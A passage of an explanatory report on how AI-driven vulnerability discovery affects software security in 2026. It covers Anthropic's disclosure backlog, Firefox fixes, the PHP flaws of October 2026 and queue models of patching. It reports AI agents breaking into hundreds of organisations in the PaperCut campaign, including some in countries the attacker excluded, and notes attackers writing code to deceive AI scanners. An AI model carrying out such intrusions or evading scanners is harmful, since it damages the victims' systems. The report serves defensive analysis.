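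Attack statistics provide a cruder check. If defenders were finding and fixing flaws before attackers could use them, zero-day attacks should eventually become rarer. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that software makers and researchers disclosed 5,045 vulnerabilities in January and 10,740 in August. Over those eight months, attackers exploited 141 different vulnerabilities, more than the 127 in all of 2025. Google's researchers attribute the increase in exploitation to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws, and don't see a surge of new zero-days.

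That could be because defenders are reducing the supply of zero-days, or because AI has made published flaws easier to attack, so criminals have less need for secret ones. The flaws that AI finds do seem to be the kind attackers want. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of them could let an attacker run code on someone else's machine.

### Are the flaws running out?

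Even if attackers and defenders mostly find different flaws, defenders would eventually win if they could find nearly all of them. Mozilla thinks this is now possible for Firefox. It argues that "the defects are finite" because people designed the browser in modules so that other people could understand it. Until now, an attacker could spend months of expert work looking for one flaw that the defenders' machines had missed. That advantage shrinks if machines can find everything that experts can.

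The older evidence on depletion is mixed. Rescorla tested whether people found flaws in a piece of software less often as it aged, and could not rule out a constant rate. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter followed OpenBSD, whose developers take unusual care over security, through 15 versions and seven and a half years. They found that reports of flaws in the oldest code became less frequent, but the median lifetime of those flaws was at least 2.6 years. About 38 percent of the reported vulnerabilities came from code added after the study period began.

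How a search affects the total depends on this inflow of new flaws. Suppose a program has 500 flaws, its developers find and fix a fifth of them each year, and new code adds 100. The developers then fix 100 a year and the total never changes. If a better model lets them find and fix two fifths a year, they fix 200 in the first year, 160 in the second and 136 in the third. Eventually they are back to fixing 100 a year, but the program has only 250 flaws. So when defenders are making progress, discoveries should rise sharply and then decline, and they can fall all the way back to their old level. But if developers also use AI to write code faster, and new flaws rise from 100 to 200 a year, the total stays at 500. Mozilla acknowledges a version of this risk in a footnote, warning that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand.

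Firefox has had a burst of discoveries, but it is too early to say whether the decline has started. In May, Mozilla wrote that it still had old flaws to find. OpenAI found 81 high-severity flaws after the 271 fixes in April, so many serious flaws had survived the first big search. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reports that Firefox 159, released on October 27, fixed 167 flaws, 108 of them high severity. Firefox 150 had fixed 316 flaws from Mozilla's internal searches alone.

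That looks like a fall, but Firefox has followed a faster release schedule since September, so each release may cover less work. The count also depends on how many fixes the engineers finish, not just how many flaws exist. The number of public advisories is an even less reliable measure of flaws. In April Mozilla covered those 316 flaws with three advisories. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory flaw it finds itself. Counting advisories could therefore give the false impression that Firefox became far less safe over the summer.

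Mozilla is also trying to reduce the number of new flaws entering its code. In May it planned to have its AI system check each change as developers add it, which might catch flaws before they reach users. The results from DARPA's competition suggest that AI's clearest advantage over fuzzing is in checking code changes.

A design change can protect software better than many separate fixes. Researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with certain shared objects in the browser's most trusted part. Mozilla locked those objects by default rather than fixing each case separately. Its engineers later read the logs of the AI search and found that the model had tried the same route many times and that the lock had stopped it. The lock also covers any code that Mozilla's developers write in the future.

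## Do the flaws that AI finds get fixed?

Mozilla could fix hundreds of Firefox flaws in a month because the reports went to its own paid engineers. Most open-source components have no such staff. When an outside company searches them with AI, the reports go to maintainers who may be volunteers and may not have asked for the work. The fullest public record of how maintainers respond comes from Anthropic, which has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects alongside Project Glasswing. By November 2, 2026, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

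### From candidate to patch

Anthropic's models first produce candidates, which *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines as distinct crashes or suspected flaws before anyone has checked them. Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 candidates on its public dashboard by November 2. Six outside security firms try to reproduce some of these, judge how serious they are and write reports for the maintainers. The firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and judged 6,009 valid.

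Only 1,862 of those had gone to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates, or real bugs that maintainers were unlikely to fix, but Anthropic says many confirmed flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. It had also sent maintainers 3,225 findings without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. In total, 680 projects had received 5,087 reports. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 of these reports and patched 629 flaws.

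The dashboard began in May, and a post to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), reproduces its early totals. The May candidate count comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

| | May 22 | November 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
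| Flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three flaws a day. The actual number of reports was higher, because Anthropic removed many duplicates from its totals in November. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6 to 12 percent, but the number still waiting for one tripled. At three patches a day, maintainers would need almost four years to clear that backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

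The 12 percent is probably not final, because many maintainers were still within the usual disclosure window. By convention, the finder of a flaw waits 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. In September VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, calculated that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's findings had reached a maintainer, which comes to about 2,560. So roughly half of the November reports were less than ten weeks old. But even if all 629 patches were for flaws in the older half, maintainers would have fixed only about a quarter of those flaws.

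The count also leaves out some patches, because maintainers often fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic, which uses Claude to look for these fixes, expects to miss some. And some of the 3,225 unchecked reports must be wrong and will never need a patch. But even if all of them were false alarms, maintainers would have patched at most a third of the 1,862 flaws that an outside firm had confirmed.

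Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only patched flaws and leaves out the slowest cases, which make up the backlog, so it looks much better than the totals do.

### Two counts of the fixes

The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost none of the flaws had patches. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) he called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic wanted people to trust it without seeing the details. But coordinated disclosure requires some secrecy, so as a compromise Anthropic keeps a public ledger with a digital fingerprint of each report. Once the details are published, anyone can check them against the fingerprint to see whether Anthropic has changed its findings, but until then outsiders can't tell whether a given flaw matters.

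VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) was harsher. It counted 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since then. Maintainers had never seen almost 33,000 of the 37,966 total findings, so comparing fixes with that total makes them look less responsive than they were.

Both 217 and 629 are Anthropic's own figures. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German comparison of the two accounts, traces the 217 to ledger entries with the status "fixed". The 629 are flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. Anthropic doesn't explain why so many patched flaws lack the "fixed" status. The ledger may lag, since Anthropic reveals an entry's details only after its disclosure window closes, often weeks after the patch.

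VulnCheck's own research suggests that 217 fixes is too low. It found 442 CVE records, the standard public entries for vulnerabilities, that credit Anthropic. A CVE record doesn't guarantee a fix, and one flaw can have two records, but twice as many records as fixes would be odd, so 629 is probably closer to the true number. With either figure, maintainers have not yet fixed the great majority of the flaws Anthropic has reported to them.

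VulnCheck also noticed that the ledger's duplicates had risen from two to more than 1,600. Anthropic uses "duplicate" for a finding that matches another of its own findings, so the increase shows that its models often report the same flaw twice. VulnCheck took it as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending, but the count isn't evidence that different searchers find the same flaws.

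### What reaches the maintainers

Several maintainers told Anthropic in May that they had no capacity to spare, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Open-source projects and the security teams of software companies told VulnCheck much the same in June.

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a free tool that many programs use to transfer data, described receiving five "confirmed" findings from Claude Mythos Preview in May. After hours of checking, according to Cornelißen, only one remained, and it was low severity. Of 34 later reports from Anthropic that curl has published, VulnCheck says the project decided 19 were not vulnerabilities and rated six as low severity. The other nine were still awaiting a decision.

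This is much worse than the outside firms' 94 percent, but the two figures measure different things. The firms count any real bug, even one the maintainer will never fix, while maintainers consider whether the bug would help an attacker. There is a similar gap in severity ratings. In an analysis Cornelißen cites, maintainers rated 51.3 percent of a set of flaws as high or critical, while Claude rated 91.5 percent that way, which is too many for the rating to help anyone decide which reports to read first.

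In October Anthropic shifted more of the checking to maintainers by launching an opt-in scanner that sends projects reports before a person has looked at them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), Anthropic had by then sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for bulk delivery. By November it had lowered its count of such reports to 3,225, mostly, it seems, by removing duplicates, which would mean that many maintainers had been reading about the same flaw more than once.

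Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because of what it calls an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. It has in effect given up coordinated disclosure for these flaws to save its maintainers' time. Other people can help sort the reports and see what has already been reported, but attackers can also read them before there is a fix.

The security team for the programming language PHP has kept its reports private and automated some of the sorting. Daubois (2026) writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that between July 1 and mid-October the team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 reports, about seven for each vulnerability published, because they were duplicates, did not reproduce or did not describe a vulnerability. Ruling out an AI-written report of a crash that nobody can reproduce takes as long as confirming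 a real flaw.

The team uses an OpenAI model to test whether a reported attack works and to group reports that have the same cause. A person still makes every decision and writes or reviews every patch, and a backlog remains. The team also spends time on bugs that are not vulnerabilities, because fixing them makes PHP more robust and prevents future reports. Barron (2026) announced in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* that a grant was paying for a developer to work on these bugs for a while.

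Many projects rely on GitHub to issue CVE numbers for their flaws, and Daubois says that some of these requests now take weeks. PHP avoids the wait because it issues its own numbers.

Careful reporting seems to help a lot. Cornelißen runs a small AI search and has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, checking each one first and attaching a demonstration. Maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. These figures are his own, and he may have picked responsive maintainers. The drawback is that he has reported far fewer flaws than Anthropic's 5,087.

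### Can AI write the patches as well?

When reports pile up, the natural response is to send a patch with each one, and companies already do something similar with their own code. Anthropic says that customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks. That is about 100 a day, compared with three a day for the maintainers in Anthropic's open-source programme. Anthropic sells the product and doesn't say how serious the flaws were, but the gap is far too large to come from the model alone. Anthropic says this is because a company can change its own code at once, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and private coordination.

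Patch quality is another obstacle. Of Claude Code's 53 patches in the test described earlier, 20 were wrong despite passing every automated check. A maintainer who accepted them all would have left 20 flaws open. That could be worse than leaving the reports open, because everyone would believe the flaws were fixed and stop looking for them. So the maintainer has to read all 53, and the patches save time only if reading one is much quicker than writing one. That is probably true for a patch that adds a missing length check, but probably not for one that changes how a program manages memory, where most of the work is understanding what else the change will affect.

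### Two models of the repair queue

Mathematical models can show whether finding flaws faster helps when repairs are slow. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* models a system in which new flaws appear at a steady average rate. Defenders take a random amount of time to discover each flaw, then add it to a queue and patch the flaws in order. Attackers may find the same flaw in the meantime, and each active attacker attracts others. The model measures harm by the average number of times attackers exploit a flaw before defenders patch it.

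The result depends on three speeds:

- **Attacker growth** is the rate at which an active attacker attracts new ones, minus the rate at which attackers exploit the flaw and leave.
- **Discovery** is how fast defenders find a given flaw.
- **Effective patching** is the defenders' patching capacity minus the rate at which new flaws arrive. A team that can patch 1 flaw a week when 0.8 new ones arrive has an effective rate of only 0.2.

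The expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if the growth rate of attackers is lower than both the discovery rate and the effective patching rate. The chance that a flaw is still open shrinks exponentially over time, but the number of attackers grows exponentially. If attacker numbers grow faster than that chance shrinks, the few flaws that stay open for a very long time attract so many exploits that the average is infinite, even though most flaws might see very few.

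Write *κ* for attacker growth, *δ* for discovery and *m* for effective patching. Let *θ* be the rate at which an attacker exploits the flaw and leaves, and *λ*₀ the rate at which attackers turn up without being attracted by others. With a little rearranging, the model's formula is

expected exploits per flaw = (*θλ*₀ / *κ*) × [ (*δ* + *m* − *κ*) / ((*δ* − *κ*)(*m* − *κ*)) − 1/*δ* − 1/*m* ].

The paper's example sets *θ* at 0.25, *λ*₀ at 0.4 and patching capacity at 1, with new flaws arriving at a rate of 0.8. The top and bottom rows below show the paper's results, and the other rows come from the same formula.

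| What AI doubles | Attacker growth | Discovery | Effective patching | Expected exploits per flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| Discovery | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.20 | about 16 |
| Patching | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1.20 | about 5 |
| Discovery and patching | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.20 | about 0.9 |
| Discovery, patching and attack | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | no finite average |

Doubling patching capacity does much more good than doubling discovery. New flaws already use 0.8 of the original capacity of 1, so raising capacity to 2 increases the spare capacity sixfold, from 0.2 to 1.2. Real maintainers with little time left after routine work may be in a similar position, in which case modest help with patching could make a large difference.

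The last row is the paper's main warning, since an equal improvement on both sides raises the average number of exploits per flaw from 34 to infinity. This result depends heavily on the assumption that AI doubles the rate at which attackers attract others but not the rate at which they exploit a flaw and move on, which makes attacker growth more than triple. If AI doubled both rates, growth would be 0.30 and the formula would give about 7 exploits per flaw. The average also stays finite in a version of the paper's model where attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw.

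In this model, faster discovery never hurts because, over the long run, flaws join the queue at the rate developers create them, however quickly defenders find each one. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) adds a stock of old, undiscovered flaws and gets a less favorable result.

Suppose that a project has 1,000 undiscovered flaws, that searchers find 1 percent of the remaining ones each month and that maintainers can fix 15 a month. Ten reports arrive in the first month, and the maintainers keep up. If AI makes the search ten times faster, 100 reports arrive in the first month and 85 go into the backlog. Even if nobody adds a new flaw, the backlog grows for 19 months to about 580, and maintainers need more than five years from the start to clear it. Faghani adds that overload makes people worse at choosing what to fix first, so dangerous flaws wait behind trivial ones.

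Faghani simulated 260 connected systems and found that the backlog and the damage both rose as the search for flaws got faster. With searching at eight times its normal speed, he tried doubling the repair capacity and, separately, weakening the connections between systems by 60 percent. The final risk score was 0.66 with faster repair, 0.83 with weaker connections and 0.62 with both. Faster repair did considerably more in these results, although Faghani suggests that weaker connections can matter more in networks like this one.

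Neither model is fitted to data from software supply chains. The numbers in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* are illustrative, and Faghani describes his simulation as synthetic. Anthropic's totals, with seven reports for every patch, do resemble the overload in his simulation. But his model starts timing attackers when someone discovers a flaw, so it may overstate the danger of a backlog. If the reports stay private, a long backlog is mostly a missed chance to fix flaws. A privately reported flaw is no easier to attack than it was before anyone found it, unless the details leak, the deadline for publishing them passes or an attacker finds it independently.

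### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP runs on about 70 percent of websites. On October 21, 2026, its developers fixed two related flaws that could let an outsider run code on a web server. Almost every difficulty described above came up in the process.

A developer had noticed the first signs of the problem in 2024 while fixing something else that a security audit had found, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Nobody could show a working attack, so other flaws took priority. The security team drafted several fixes, but each had a drawback. One might break existing programs, another might give attackers a new way to crash a server, and another would have required changes to many add-ons that other people maintain. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so work stopped and restarted for months.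 The Foundation calls this a "structural failure". An AI tool that wrote patches would have been little use here, since the team already had several and needed to choose one.

On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack with the same underlying cause. Calif was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, and *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) credits AI with part of the work. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and the security company Wiz did so on August 24. The fix immediately became the Foundation's top priority. Several people worked on it full time, eventually through weekends, and released it 71 days after Calif's report. The reports showed that an old, neglected problem was dangerous, which ended the argument about whether to accept the drawbacks of fixing it.

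The plan was to get the fix to the largest web hosts before telling the public. This worked until October 20, two days before the planned release, when the flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate online. The developers released the fix the next day. EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) reports that a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages after they moved up the release date.

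At least one attacker tried to use the flaws four days before they were repaired. Amazon recorded the attempt on October 17, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Whittaker thinks that the attacker had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. If the details were stolen, the private queue itself caused harm, as in Faghani's model. Otherwise, the only problem was that the repair came too late.

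Large-scale attempts to exploit the flaws began soon after the release. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*, reports that the internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed by October 22. Banks in Japan nevertheless went offline. The following week, the security analyst Adrian Sanabria noted that attacks had worked against decoy servers but knew of no real break-in. The flaws were unusually hard to exploit, so the people running PHP had more time than usual to respond.

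InfoQ reports that on the day of the release, many users were still working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had installed. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that many servers were running outdated versions. On October 30, Whittaker wrote that millions of websites and servers remained unpatched. Both queue models count a flaw as gone once it is repaired, but a flaw in a widely used component remains for each user until that user installs the update.

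The repair was also incomplete. On October 23, two days after the release, another serious PHP flaw became public, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, did not expect a fix until about November 19. The update released that day fixed seven critical flaws, one of which existed because an October fix had been incomplete, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*. Everyone who had hurried to install the October update had to install another. Experts had worked on the October release for ten weeks and still missed something, so patches written by experts need a second look too, as AI-written ones do.

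Some users cannot install either one. PHP's developers no longer support version 8.1 or older, and Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that these versions will get no official fix. Anyone still running them has to move to a newer version, which can mean rewriting parts of their own software. Sanabria points out that PHP is also built into routers, storage devices and office equipment. Their owners may not know it is there, and usually have to wait for the manufacturer to send an update.

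## Who else gains from the same models?

A model that can find a flaw for a maintainer can also find it for an attacker, which is the most obvious objection to the claim that better models favour defenders. Fixes can help attackers too, because anyone can compare an open-source program before and after a fix and see where the flaw was. Murphy and Stone expect AI to let attackers with little training turn the public description of a flaw into a working attack before slower organisations have installed the fix. They also point out that a program with one flaw often has similar ones elsewhere, so an attacker who finds several can get back in after the maintainer fixes the first.

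Defenders may get a new model first, and can read their own source code even when attackers can't. Their biggest advantage is that a maintainer can fix a flaw once for all users, while an attacker has to break into each victim separately. But users still have to install the fix, and AI agents may let attackers break into each extra victim with very little effort.

### Attackers who used AI

In May 2026 Google announced that it had, for the first time, identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a criminal group had found a way around the two-factor login of a popular open-source administration tool and planned to use it against many victims. Google told the tool's developers, who fixed the flaw. The group's own mistakes probably also hindered the attack. Google based its conclusion partly on oddities in the code,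 such as a severity score that the model had made up. A more careful attacker would have removed these, so other cases may well have gone unrecognised. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers as moving from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use of AI.

A campaign against PaperCut, a program for managing printers, got much further. In late August, its maker released emergency fixes for two flaws that attackers were already exploiting. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* reports that on August 31 an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, used AI to build and test an exploit for the same two flaws. *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the attacker went from an empty workspace to the first real victim in under four hours. AI agents then did most of the work of breaking into at least 440 copies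 of the program at 395 organisations in 48 countries, including eleven organisations within 26 seconds.

The agents collected login details from 280 victims but took full control of the network at only 12. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker meant to steal data, demand ransoms or sell the access, so the eventual damage is unknown. The attacker had listed 28 countries to avoid, most of them in the former Soviet region, but the agents broke into organisations in several of them, including Russia.

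The attacker broke into customers' copies of the program and did not alter the version that PaperCut delivers, so this was not a supply-chain attack. It still shows the limits of fixing a flaw once for everyone, because the fix existed before this campaign began and hundreds of organisations had presumably not installed it.

Neither case shows which side gains more overall, a question that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had left open in February.

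### Have attacks kept pace with discoveries?

Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded flaws in 2026 by November 13. Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck describes the share that attackers exploit as stable at about 1.4 percent. If the share was the same in 2025, the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled too.

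It has not doubled so far. VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, equal to 1.8 percent of the flaws recorded that year. By mid-November 2026 it had added 1,363, an increase of 54 percent with about seven weeks of the year left. (The list includes flaws of any age, so these percentages compare two yearly counts. They do not give the chance that attackers will use a new flaw.)

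Most of the increase came late in the year. Garrity's *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* counted 495 newly exploited flaws from January to June, only 10 percent more than in the previous six months. The figures in the last column are the November totals minus those for the first half.

| | 2025 | January to June 2026 | July to mid-November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws recorded per day | 132 | about 195 | about 475 |
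| Newly exploited flaws per day | 2.4 | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| Exploited as a share of recorded | 1.8% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

In the first half of 2026, discoveries grew much faster than attacks, as defenders would hope. Since July, both have more than doubled. If the recent pace continues, VulnCheck will have added about 1,670 exploited flaws by the end of the year, nearly twice as many as in 2025.

Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines VulnCheck's list with several others, shows only 674 newly listed flaws for the first eight months of the year. VulnCheck therefore seems to have added about half of its 1,363 flaws in some ten weeks. Attackers may have become that much busier, but the late jump may also partly reflect VulnCheck catching up on old cases.

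Other counts also show that attacks have grown, though less than discoveries. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that recorded flaws rose 105 percent over a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37 percent. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google's count of exploited flaws rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026, but zero-days rose only from 8 a month to 11. If the larger count includes the zero-days, flaws that attackers first used after a fix or public warning rose from about 2.5 a month to 7. These numbers are small, but they fit the worry that published fixes help attackers.

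The evidence on whether attackers are getting faster is mixed. Garrity found that the median time from publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Yet attackers used only about 200 flaws within a month of publication, in line with the two previous years. Some attacks come very quickly. VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR, free software for health records, on November 8. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attackers were using five of them against VulnCheck's decoy servers within 24 hours. An estimated 100,000 medical providers use OpenEMR, and few can have updated that fast.

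None of these totals can show how much AI helps attackers, because lists of exploited flaws don't record whether the attacker used AI. The exploited share is especially hard to interpret. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which is one reason Zero Day Clock doesn't divide one count by the other. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* adds that GitHub and VulnCheck have been filling in old records. Both changes lower the share even if nobody is safer. The number of exploited flaws is more informative, but it omits attacks that nobody has noticed and often lags by months or years. In early December, none of the OpenEMR flaws was on the US government's list. The number also doesn't measure how many victims each flaw has, so the 395 organisations in the PaperCut campaign account for only two entries.

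According to VulnCheck, attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help, or 1.3 percent, about the same share as for flaws in general. VulnCheck says attackers have used one that a researcher found by searching ActiveMQ, a messaging program from the Apache Software Foundation, with Claude. So flaws found with AI don't seem unusually dangerous once they are public. That is mildly reassuring about AI defenders, but we can't infer much from it about what attackers find with their own models, since they don't report it.

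### How states use supply chains

A government that wants to spy on other governments can save a lot of effort by compromising software they all use. In April 2021 the US government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, for the SolarWinds attack of 2020. Roughly 18,000 organisations had installed the altered product, but the White House said the intruders used it to break into only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

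North Korea also uses software supply chain attacks to make money. US officials say its hackers' earnings help it evade sanctions and pay for nuclear weapons (Defense One, 2026). In March 2026, attackers tricked a maintainer of axios, a JavaScript library with more than 100 million downloads a week, and published a malicious update. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* links this attack to the compromise of two other popular packages, debug and chalk, in September 2025. The security company Wiz says the September attack affected roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours. AWS also found what looks like a rehearsal in March 2025, in a little-used package called typo-crypto.

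Attribution is less certain for these attacks than for SolarWinds. AWS has "medium confidence" that one North Korean group carried out all four, although others had already blamed the group for the axios attack. The evidence is the methods and code that the attacks shared, and signs from the servers that controlled the malware. Murphy and Stone expect AI to weaken this kind of evidence, because attackers can use it to write new code for each operation instead of reusing old code. If they are right, states and criminals will have less reason to fear being identified.

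AWS's account, published in July 2026 and revised in August, also describes attackers in general using generative AI to produce convincing documentation, project histories and fake maintainers, but does not claim that the group used it in these four attacks. Such uses could matter a great deal for attacks like the one on axios, where the hard part was deceiving a person. AWS has seen some attackers spend weeks or months building a good reputation before attacking. A team can maintain only a limited number of false identities by hand, and AI might let it run dozens.

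The attackers who compromised axios didn't need a vulnerability in its code, so searching for one would not have prevented the attack. Even if defenders were much better than attackers at finding flaws, this kind of attack would still be possible.

### How long a head start lasts

Project Glasswing is an example of staged access, in which a developer gives selected defenders a new model before others can use it. According to Cogent's *Glasswing's First Month*, about 50 organisations were admitted. Such restrictions become much less effective once somebody releases a comparable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. Cogent, which sells security software, expects that to take 12 to 18 months, but it gives no calculation for the estimate, and the gap could easily be shorter.

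The value of a head start depends on how many flaws maintainers can fix before it ends. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a restricted model finds 60 of them. If the maintainers fix all 60 before attackers get an equally good model, 40 flaws remain. The attackers will find none of these if their model detects exactly the same flaws as the first, or about 24 if its finds are independent. If the maintainers have fixed only 20 by then, the attackers will find between 40 and 48, so the unfinished repairs help them more than the difference in which flaws the models detect.

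Mozilla could fix hundreds of Firefox flaws in a month, so even a short head start helped it a lot. At their recent pace, open-source maintainers would need almost four years to patch the flaws Anthropic had reported to them by November, far longer than Cogent's 12 to 18 months. Maintainers hadn't yet been told about many other flaws. VulnCheck calculated that Anthropic, at its early pace, would take about 2.4 years to send out its first 23,000 findings. VulnCheck expected other people with AI to find many of the same flaws in the meantime.

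Doubling the rate of repair would help as much here as doubling the head start. It may also be easier, since a company that restricts its own model cannot control when a competitor releases a similar one.

A head start also does little against attacks on flaws that are already public, because these attacks don't require the best model. The PaperCut attacker used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with OpenAI's Codex software. DeepSeek has released the weights of its main models, so closing one account would not stop an attacker from running a copy elsewhere.

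Francis deSouza, who runs Google Cloud's security business, predicts that code will become harder to exploit than ever once developers use these models as they write it (*Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, 2026). But deSouza also warns of "a critical window of risk" before then. Old software will stay in use throughout that window, often with nobody to maintain it.

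### The defenders left behind

Murphy and Stone worry most about what they call trailing-edge organisations, which run old software, have few security staff and are slow to install updates. There are many such organisations. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40 percent had adopted two-factor login.

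They argue that such organisations have survived because skilled attackers are scarce. Suppose breaking into a school brings in $200 on average and takes an expert a day. If the expert could earn $500 that day doing something else, the school is fairly safe however bad its security is. If AI agents can do the same job for $5, the school becomes a target, although nothing about it has changed.

The PaperCut campaign seems to closely resemble this. More than half of the victims were in education, which GreyNoise attributes to who buys PaperCut rather than to deliberate targeting. At one US high school, the agents went from the first break-in to full control of the network in seven minutes. They also attacked 11 organisations in 26 seconds, which no human team could have done by hand. GreyNoise doesn't report what the campaign cost, so a human team might still have found these victims profitable.

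Giving trailing-edge organisations a model that finds flaws may not help them much. In 2017 attackers stole records on about 148 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax through a flaw in Apache Struts, an open-source component. The fix was already public, and Equifax had updated most of its systems within days of a US government warning, but it missed one old application. The attack began two months later, and Equifax took 76 days to notice it. Equifax had not acted on an audit years earlier that recommended automatic updates and an accurate list of its systems. AI could help keep such a list, but a company still has to decide to pay for the work. Murphy and Stone doubt that many companies will do so before an attack has cost them a lot of money.

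Access also differs between countries. Project Glasswing began with large US firms, while about three quarters of the PaperCut victims were outside the United States. Organisations elsewhere benefit when a US company finds a flaw in a component they also use, if they install the fix. They benefit much less if they depend on software used only in their own country, such as a local payroll program or a tax office's website. The Glasswing partners have little reason to search that code, but if it is public, an attacker with an open-weight model can search it.

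Unpaid maintainers have received some help. When it launched Project Glasswing, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It says $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation to help maintainers respond to the changes AI is bringing. AWS and other organisations have together put $12.5 million into defending open-source software against AI-driven attacks. AWS also joined the Linux Foundation and others in Akrites, an effort to protect critical open-source projects.

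These sums are small compared with the work. At $150,000 a year each, $12.5 million would pay about 83 developers for one year. Divided equally among the 680 projects that had received Anthropic's reports by November, it would come to about $18,000 per project. The credits have a far higher face value, but they pay for computing, which can help a maintainer find flaws or draft patches. Anthropic's opt-in scanner already sends reports to projects that want them, and the maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down were short of time to read the reports they already had.

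## Can AI recognise code written to do harm?

An AI system can often prove a suspected accidental flaw is real by making the program crash. Planted code rarely crashes, because it does what its author wanted. It may read a file, encode data and send it somewhere, but harmless programs do all of that too. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two Python packages that use many of the same commands, one to process images and the other to send details of the user's system to an outside server. Three leading scanners wrongly flagged the image package as malicious. To tell the two apart, a detector has to judge what the code is for.

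An attacker can also test malicious code against the scanners defenders use and rewrite it to avoid detection before uploading it, whereas an accidental flaw stays the same when scanners improve. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers already write code to deceive AI scanners, and that this makes the scanners miss more of it.

Most attackers reuse malicious code, which helps defenders. Guo and colleagues collected 8,543 malicious packages and found only 2,283 distinct pieces of malicious code in them, because attackers upload the same code in batches under many names. A detector that recognises last month's malware will therefore catch a lot of this month's, but it may still do badly against the few attackers who write something new.

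### From a package to a verdict

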